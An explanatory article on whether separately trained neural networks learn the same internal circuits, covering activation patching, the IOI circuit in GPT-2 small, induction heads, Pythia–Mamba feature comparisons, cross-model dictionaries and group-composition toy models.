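# Do Neural Networks Learn the Same Circuits? The Universality Hypothesis Within and Across Model Families

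## Circuits, model families and the universality conjecture

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that separately trained neural networks learn the same internal mechanisms. It is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers choose how a network learns, but they do not write the resulting computation, which is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but it is harder to tell whether their mechanisms also differ, because different weights can compute the same thing. In language models, researchers usually compare circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one particular behaviour.

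### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models studied in this field are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which determines how probable that token is as the next one. Each token of the text enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

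An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values, applies a linear map to the average, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when the word's position has a large weight in this average.

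Heads and MLP blocks add to the vector and never overwrite it, so at any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything the components so far have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total, the residual stream, as the channel through which components exchange information. A head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote, whatever the layers between them added. This makes the network a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges run from each component to the later ones that read its output. A circuit is the subgraph of components and edges responsible for a given behaviour.

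The word "circuit" first had a finer-grained meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on vision models, defined circuits as features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers that its neurons output on a given input), or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. It typically responds to something that a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle. Studies of language models have more often used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, which is coarser but doesn't require researchers to identify the features first.

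### How researchers find a circuit

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They chose the task partly because a short recipe solves it: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

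To see which components produce that difference, researchers use activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out as three runs of the model. The first is on the clean prompt above, and the researcher saves the activations. The second is on a corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The third repeats the corrupted prompt, except that the researcher overwrites the output of one component, say a single head, with its saved value from the clean run. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that head carries information on which the answer depends. The score for the head is a normalised logit difference (LD):

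score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Because the two prompts mirror each other, a clean logit difference of about +3.5 corresponds to a corrupted one of about −3.5, and a head scores 0.5 if patching it makes the two names equally likely.

The patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient to recover the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the component is necessary for it. If a head C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough for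 C, the results reverse. The paper also points out that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Components that register what both prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name, will score near zero on the John and Mary pair even if the model needs them.

Patching heads one at a time misses a lot. When Zhang and Nanda did it over 500 IOI prompts with this kind of corruption, scoring by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the answer to the output. Wang and colleagues had found the others with path patching, a more targeted method. It changes only what a head sends to a chosen target, rather than to every later component as ordinary patching does, which lets researchers distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found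 the heads that act on them directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

In the order in which the model computes, the main part of the circuit runs as follows:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the queries of the name-mover heads, which lowers the weight that those heads place on "John".
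- **Name-mover heads** also act at "to". With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

The evidence for these roles goes beyond attention patterns. For example, to test whether name movers copy names in general, the team fed name tokens through each head's relevant weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five logits. It did more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

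The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, use the output of previous-token heads to supply a second signal that the token is a duplicate. Eight backup name movers normally do not move the name, but take over if researchers disable the regular ones. Disabling all three regular name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%.

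All this took a lot of manual work, and later methods automate the search by pruning edges. The ACDC algorithm, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards through the graph from the output, patches each edge with a corrupted activation, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. This requires a separate run of the model for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces these runs with an estimate, which is the change in an edge's activation between the original and corrupted prompts multiplied by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead attaches an adjustable mask to the edges and uses gradient descent to learn which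 edges can be removed. This method has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

Barez and colleagues note that each shortcut has drawbacks. ACDC's result depends on the deletion threshold and the order of pruning, the gradient estimate can miss interactions between edges, and learned masks introduce randomness. Two researchers who study the same model on the same task may therefore extract different circuits, which complicates comparing circuits between models.

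A candidate circuit must still be tested for faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all other heads with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. The circuit alone fell 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

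A high score like this does not single out one circuit as the right one, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. The team therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original effect. The 26 heads therefore explain much of what GPT-2 small does with the prompt, but clearly not all of it.

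The score also depends on what counts as "outside" the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an edge-level test, which preserves only the edges the algorithm selected, from a more lenient source-level test, which preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. In their experiments on a copying task, the lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors state which test they ran.

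### The conjecture and what depends on it

Olah and colleagues stated the hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three claims that they labelled speculative, and they compared the set to an early statement of cell theory whose third claim proved badly wrong. They had found a couple of low-level visual features that recurred in several vision models, but called this evidence anecdotal. They said that for better evidence, researchers would have to characterise features over several layers in many models, rule out features that are merely correlated, and then show that the same weight structure connects them in each model.

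An earlier version of the idea appears in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). *Convergent Learning* compared four image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, which raised the question of whether they had learned to do so in the same way. The team paired units from different networks according to how closely their activations correlated over a large set of images. Some units had near-perfect counterparts in the other network and some had none. The 2020 conjecture goes further by including the connections between units, which could differ even if two networks contained the same units.

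The universality conjecture matters because it bears on whether a finding in one model applies to others that nobody has examined. For example, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would make more errors if the other name was repeated too. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object ("Mary", in the example) a second time, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the subject, "John", did not cause a similar increase. If other models contain the same circuit, an engineer could expect the same weakness in them without examining their internals. Otherwise, the prediction holds only for GPT-2 small, and someone has to repeat the work for each new model. A preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, produced mixed results. Again only a few heads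 acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

Olah and colleagues saw the whole field facing the same choice. If the conjecture were true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Barez and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which only general algorithms recur and the details depend on the model family or task. In that case, even a complete account of one model might not generalise to others.

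### What a family name bundles together

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama or Gemma. Its members usually differ in size but are similar in most other ways, so it is natural to expect them to share circuits. However, "family" is a vague explanation for shared circuits because the term covers at least four things.

Model families differ in architecture. Llama 3, for instance, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, and a gated MLP block. GPT-2 has neither. Families also differ in their tokenizers, which cut text into tokens. A number may enter one model whole and another digit by digit, so comparing it with something else is a different problem for each model. Families also differ in their training data and in training choices such as the length of training and the learning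 rate. If a circuit in Qwen differs from its counterpart in Llama, the difference could come from any of these factors or from several together.

Isolating the effect of one difference between models requires choosing the models deliberately. To isolate the effect of architecture, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model that has a different architecture but the same tokenizer and training text. They also included a second Pythia model trained from another seed, the random starting point of a training run. Without it, they could not have told how much of the difference came from architecture and how much would have appeared between any two runs. A comparison of Qwen with Llama or Gemma has no such control, because the developers varied several things at once.

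Researchers read the evidence so far in four ways. The convergence view holds that networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks learn the same circuits, with differences of detail. A more modest view is that the same few mechanisms recur across networks, but two models may use different ones for the same task. Others think that circuits are specific to model families, so a mechanism established in one developer's models is a poor guide to another's. The fourth view questions the method. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits extracted from a single model can differ in structure and still compute the same thing. If so, comparing the structure of extracted circuits cannot by itself show whether two models work differently.

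## The case that networks converge on the same circuits

The argument for convergence is that a hard task has few good solutions, and training tends to find the simple ones. Two capable networks that learn the same hard task should therefore develop the same mechanism, even if their initial weights differ. The strongest version of the argument extends this to networks with different architectures. The networks would still differ in details that don't change the mechanism, such as which attention head does a given job or how strongly a unit fires.

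Cao and Yamins (2024), writing about neural networks as models of the brain, called the first step the contravariance principle. For a network of a given size, the harder the task, the fewer the solutions, and the more any two of them must have in common. A network can tell bright images from dark ones in many ways, but it has far fewer ways to name a thousand kinds of object. Cao and Yamins did not give a precise measure of how hard a task is or how many solutions it has. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) define task difficulty mathematically and prove a version of the principle.

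### What the theory proves and what it assumes

The theory applies to layered networks in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. With the ReLU function, the unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero if the sum is negative. When two networks, A and B, receive the same inputs, a layer in A and a layer in B are "weakly aligned" if one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts all of A's sums into B's. They are "strongly aligned" if their units pair off one to one, with each pair computing the same sum up to a scaling factor. Weak alignment looks much looser, because the map may mix A's units in any proportions.

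The first theorem shows that, for a hard enough task, the two conditions coincide if the networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers. Suppose network A has two units that compute the sums a and b, while network B has two units that compute a + b and a − b. These layers are weakly aligned because a linear map converts one pair into the other. After the ReLU, A's outputs bend where a = 0 and where b = 0, while B's bend where a = −b and where a = b. An affine map can stretch and mix outputs, but it cannot move a bend to different inputs, so if the next layers use these bends, those layers cannot be weakly aligned. Weak alignment on both sides of the nonlinearity therefore requires the units themselves to match.

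This reasoning applies only to units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its sum is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and if the next layer gives its output some weight. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can reach a given level of performance. Then

matched fraction of A's units ≥ m / d

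In this theory, m measures how hard the task is. If a layer has 3,000 units and no network can do the task using fewer than 1,500, at least half of A's units have an exact partner in B.

The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer, which roughly means that the two networks give the same answers, and works backwards from there. Each network's final layer is a weighted sum of the units one layer down. If neither network has redundant units in that lower layer, these sums can agree only when the units match, with rare exceptions. The lower layer is then strongly aligned, and the same reasoning applies to the layer below it. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

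Real networks agree only approximately, so there is also a version with errors:

matched fraction at layer r ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched (1 means perfectly), and d is the width of layer r. L is the product of a set of constants, one for each layer between r and the end. Each constant limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these constants for any real architecture. If each were 2, L² would be about a million over ten layers, and the formula would guarantee nothing unless the two networks' outputs agreed almost perfectly.

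The theorems also assume that the networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units, whereas the informal argument relies on training to produce simple solutions. Yamins and Nayebi defend this assumption indirectly. They argue that a model with far more parameters than it needs can still use most of the units in each layer, and that larger language models keep improving with more data and computing power, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They acknowledge that testing the assumption would require experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

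The backup name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit give some reason for doubt, because one would not expect them in a network without redundancy. They aren't a strict counterexample, because the theory's definition concerns distinct units within a layer and counts exact copies only once. Toy networks also provide evidence, since some have learned the same arithmetic task with different algorithms.

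The argument also assumes that training avoids the rare exceptions. They would have probability zero if training picked weights uniformly at random, which it doesn't. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

For transformers, they find that attention heads and the hidden units of MLP blocks should match between minimal solutions, while the residual stream should match only weakly. Researchers define circuits at roughly the level of heads and hidden units, so the theory bears on the universality hypothesis. However, it guarantees a match for only a fraction of the components, so particular circuits could still differ. For example, the IOI circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so another model could match GPT-2 small in four-fifths of its heads and share none of that circuit.

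Existing measurements broadly fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite Wolfram and Schein (2025), who compared several dozen open-weight language models and found that layers at the same relative depth tended to have similar activation patterns. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2020), who found that older language models resembled others of their own family more than models from different families. Both results concern activations and don't establish whether the same circuits produce them.

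### Curve detectors, induction heads and successor heads

The oldest evidence comes from vision. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, in four different image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues found a feature for curves in three newer vision models with very different training objectives, although one of them, DinoV2, responded more strongly to large curves than the other two. But two networks could compute the same feature with different circuits. Curve detectors are also among the first things that any system for recognising shapes would need.

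Induction heads are better evidence because they involve a connection between components. Suppose a text mentions someone called Mira Voss and later repeats "Mira". A model with an induction head can predict "Voss" even if the name never occurred in its training data. If each name is one token, the mechanism works as follows:

1. At the first "Voss", a previous-token head attends to the position before it and writes into the vector at "Voss" that the preceding token is "Mira".
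2. At the second "Mira", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Mira". The key at "Voss" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Voss".

Olsson and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without changes to its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) write in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the initial evidence came from small transformers with one to three layers and no MLP blocks. The heads emerged during training at the same time as the models got better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and removing the heads weakened that ability.

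Yin and Steinhardt then looked for induction heads in 12 models from three families: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Because the tokens were random, the models could not have memorised the sequence. The heads with the highest scores were generally in the early-middle layers. The motif therefore recurs across families, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

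How important induction heads are for in-context learning is a separate question. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then names an eleventh country, a function-vector head encodes something like "give the capital". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt saved each head's average output on such prompts, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it restored the right answer.

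The two sets of heads barely overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. Function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing strong induction heads may also remove function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to identify the heads, and removed random heads for comparison.

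In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally. The earlier studies had mostly used small models and a different measure, the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

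Induction heads may still help models develop function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and changed later, while none changed in the opposite direction. But Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the results challenge strong versions of universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with model size. Finding an induction head in a new model does not establish what the model uses it for.

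Successor heads are a second motif that recurs across model families. They map a token to the next one in a natural order, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) reported them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. It also found that heads in different models relied on similar internal features, which group numbers by their last digit. The heads are therefore alike in more than behaviour, but they perform a single step that larger circuits could use in different ways.

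### A transformer and a Mamba

Both motifs consist of attention heads, so finding them in several transformers does not test whether networks with different architectures also converge. Mamba, the non-transformer that Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia in *Towards Universality*, has no attention heads. Each layer instead keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token as it reads from left to right. The current token determines how much of the old state the layer keeps and what it adds. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token's information with that of the few tokens before it. A transformer can look back at any earlier position, but Mamba must already have stored the information it needs in its state.

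The team compared Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Individual neurons were a poor basis for comparison, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

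x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active. A penalty during training keeps most of these strengths at zero. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features for each layer of both models.

They then ran a million tokens of text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated most closely with it. The average of these best correlations was 0.681. On its own that number is hard to interpret, because the best of several hundred thousand candidates will correlate to some extent by chance, and because two SAEs trained on the very same model do not find identical features. The team therefore ran several comparisons:

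| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia features, two SAE runs on one model | SAE training only | 0.806 |
| Pythia features, two models | Also the model's seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba features | Also the architecture | 0.681 |
| Pythia and Mamba neurons | Architecture, without SAEs | 0.291 |
| Pythia features and a random SAE | Chance baseline | Below 0.196 in at least 99% of cases (estimated) |

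The correlation between Pythia and Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Retraining the SAE on the same model accounts for 0.194 of that gap, a new seed adds 0.081, and the change of architecture adds only 0.044. These contributions may not be additive, and the search in Mamba had an advantage because it covered twice as many layers as the search in the second Pythia. The team also matched features from Mamba to Pythia and reports the same conclusion. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the correlations with their matches in Mamba and in the second Pythia differed by less than 0.05. The features also appeared in a similar order, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would most likely have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

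This is the best-controlled evidence for convergence across architectures, but it has two important limits. First, the features that matched best were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler also tended to have higher correlations. Second, the average combines these easy matches with pairs whose similarity is unclear. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning, and pairs between these and the best matches seemed to respond to the same theme but differed in which examples activated them most.

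The other limit is that the models share a tokenizer and training text. Two models that read the same tokens are likely to develop similar single-token features, so we can't infer from this result how well features would match between families such as Qwen and Llama.

The team also used path patching to trace how Mamba performs induction on sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. They first replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. This had by far the largest effect at layer 17. They then found that the relevant information entered that layer's state at the token after B. When they patched the inputs to the convolution at that position, changing the information from either A or B had a large effect on the prediction.

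Mamba's mechanism therefore follows the same broad steps as the transformer's, although their components have little in common. Mamba's convolution combines A with B, as the previous-token head does in a transformer. The state stores the pair, which the model uses to retrieve B when A appears again.

The timing also differs. Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, at the position after B, though it could in principle do so at B, where the convolution already has access to both tokens. The researchers call this delay "off-by-one". They also saw it in an early look at the IOI task and do not know why it happens.

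Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of circuits is only qualitative. They measured how similar the features were, using a second seed as a control, but did not measure how similar the induction circuits were, so the evidence for shared features is much stronger than the evidence for shared circuits. Still, the circuit result shows that a network without attention can learn the same kind of algorithm for induction.

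### Shared circuits in vision models

Another way to compare models is to train one dictionary on all of them at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did this for the final layers of three vision models. DinoV2 learned from images alone, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and ViT learned to classify labelled images. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but all three share one list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the program picks a model at random and encodes its activations as a short list of active concepts, Z. It then uses Z to reconstruct the activations A of all the models:

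total error = ‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

Each D contains one model's directions for the shared concepts. Because Z comes from a single model, the error is small only if that model's activations help predict the other two models' activations.

More than 1,000 of the concepts were active about equally often in all three models, and few belonged to only one. The concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions also tended to be active on the same images in all three. But despite the similar frequencies, on average only 27% of a concept's activations in DinoV2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT coincided with activations in both other models.

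*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to circuits. It builds on cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of later layers, so that researchers can trace a computation through the network. Its "Universal Circuits" span two models as well as many layers. Training rewards sparse features and requires the outputs to stay faithful to the original models.

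For each image class, such as "rabbit", the researchers pruned each model's features down to a circuit and compared the two circuits. The shared features, typically a few hundred per pair of models, alone achieved 89–98% of the full circuit's accuracy in each model. For example, if a full circuit classified 80% of images correctly, shared features that retained 89% of its accuracy would classify about 71% correctly.

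Hundreds of other features were in the joint dictionary but survived pruning in only one model's circuit. The researchers interpret these as concepts that both models represent but weight differently. The part that the two circuits share is still enough for most of the accuracy, so counting shared features could lead to a much less favourable verdict on universality than measuring accuracy.

The team also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient steps in the receiving model. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because it uses what the dictionary learned about one model to change the behaviour of another. The dictionary can translate between the two models well enough to carry over a working computation, but this doesn't require the models to have used the same mechanism. If both represent ears and fur, the dictionary could be used to build a rabbit detector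 in the second model from those parts, even if that model would have learned to recognise rabbits differently.

The main concern about joint dictionaries is that their training objective favours what the models share. A concept that helps reconstruct every model's activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one model's. Thasarathan and colleagues make this point about their own method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They also trained a separate SAE on each model and checked how many of the joint concepts it contained. Only 23% had a close match in the SAE for SigLIP, 26% in the one for DinoV2 and 38% in the one for ViT, compared with none for random vectors.

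Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. But joint training may create some of these concepts, by favouring directions that suit all three models over those that best describe any one model. The results fit both readings. As the Pythia results showed, two SAEs can disagree even when they are trained separately on the same model, so some mismatch would occur without any bias from joint training. A useful baseline would be how closely two SAEs match when trained separately on the same model, such as SigLIP.

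*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama and Qwen using a joint dictionary redesigned to isolate features unique to one model. It treats the results as leads that need further validation. Wang and colleagues warn that shared features can also be mistaken for unique ones, because two features for the same concept can respond most strongly to different examples. Lists of shared features and lists of unique features may therefore both contain errors.

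Cross-layer transcoders may also represent several steps of a computation as one, because their features can write directly to much later layers. Two models that reach the same result through different intermediate steps could then appear to share a circuit. Researchers could help rule this out by testing the intermediate steps in the original models, or by applying the same method to two models deliberately trained to use different algorithms.

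### From motifs to whole circuits

The evidence for convergence is strongest for simple mechanisms, which may be a biased sample. To continue a repeated phrase, a model has to connect each token with the one before it and retrieve that connection later. There may be few other ways to do this, which would explain why Pythia and Mamba arrived at similar solutions. A longer task leaves more choices. In IOI, for example, a model could suppress the repeated name, as GPT-2 small does, or find the unrepeated name directly. According to the convergence argument, harder tasks have fewer solutions, but difficulty here means how many units a network must use, so a task with more steps is not necessarily harder.

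Studies of more complex behaviour have found less agreement. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined tasks that combine several operations, including successor sequences, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The same search procedure worked across the models, but the circuits it found differed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two code-writing models had dedicated circuitry for many of the same concepts, but in early layers in DeepSeek and late layers in Qwen. Most defenders of convergence would accept this difference in location, since the same mechanism could occur at different depths. Differences in which components matter and how they connect are harder to reconcile with the strong view.

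A defender could reply that the models still build these circuits from the same parts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* suggests, for example, that models of OLMoE's type may build circuits for combined tasks on top of previous-token heads even when the rest of the circuit varies. If that is right, researchers could apply what they learn about the parts in one model to others, but they would still have to work out how each model combines them.

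## The case for a shared stock of solutions

Even if language models build different circuits from the same parts, a more modest form of universality may still hold, in which networks share a limited set of solutions but differ in which ones they use. The best evidence comes from very small networks that learn a single mathematical operation. Researchers can use mathematics to list possible solutions to such a task, and the networks are small enough that they can examine every weight to check which solution each network uses.

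### Group composition

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. One example is the 12 numbers on a clock face under addition, where 5 and 9 make 2. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, a and b, and is trained to predict the result, ab. In the main design, each input becomes a vector, both vectors feed one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the output is a logit for every element of the group.

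The algorithm that the team describes relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On the clock face, each number corresponds to a rotation. The number 5 is a turn of 150° and 9 is a turn of 270°. Together they make 420°, which ends in the same place as 60°, the turn for 2. In a network, the algorithm has three steps:

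1. The input weights convert a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum, the trace, is the logit for c.

If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace of any matrix in the representation. On the clock face, a rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero.

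Every finite group has a finite list of irreducible representations, the basic ones that make up all the others. S₅ has six besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The simplest of the six is the sign representation, which is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Each representation has its own circuit, and a network can run several at once and add their logits together.

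The network the team examined most closely had learned the sign and standard representations of S₅. Its input vectors could have spread over 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not raise the loss, a measure of prediction error. When the team removed the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.8 or so that random guessing would give.

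The team then repeated the analysis on seven groups, with both this design and a transformer, using four seeds for each. It concluded that every network used the same algorithm, although the choice of representations varied. Over 50 seeds on S₅, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one. Others learned more. Some networks learned 5 × 5 representations, but none learned the 6 × 6 one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

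Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They consider their results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

Networks tended to choose simpler representations, but the trend was only probabilistic. The team had expected simplicity to make the choice predictable, as a defender of strong universality might. Networks generally learned the sign representation first, but not all of them learned the rest in order of size. They also preferred the standard representation to another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

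*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) revives part of the strong view. It studies networks that combine a sequence of elements, and derives a bias towards learning smaller representations first. The bias is slight for two elements and grows with the length of the sequence, which would explain why the 2023 experiments did not clearly show it. This result is about the order of learning, so it doesn't settle which representations a network ends up with on the two-element task. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes these as varying from seed to seed, and says researchers discover them only after training.

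The more basic claim that networks learn representations at all has gained theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses training mathematically for any finite group. Its networks train on every possible pair of elements, so the analysis does not cover how a network learns to answer correctly on pairs it has never seen.

### A second reading of the same networks

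The case for weak universality depends on having identified the shared algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on S₅ and S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks keep track of cosets and do not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign, where each matrix is a single number.

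A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave the object in position 5 where it is. Combining each member of the subgroup with the same element of the larger group gives a coset. For example, the rearrangements that move the object in position 5 to position 1 form a coset.

A few hidden units are enough to detect whether the combined rearrangement belongs to that coset. Suppose the rearrangement applied first moves the object in position 5 to position j, and the one applied second moves the object in position k to position 1. Together they move the object from 5 to 1 exactly when j = k. One hidden unit adds two numbers:

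- for j = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, it receives −4, −2, 0, 2, 4
- for k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, it receives 4, 2, 0, −2, −4

The sum is zero only when j = k. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. If both units output zero, the object has moved from 5 to 1. There are 25 such pairs of start and end positions, and together they identify each of the 120 rearrangements.

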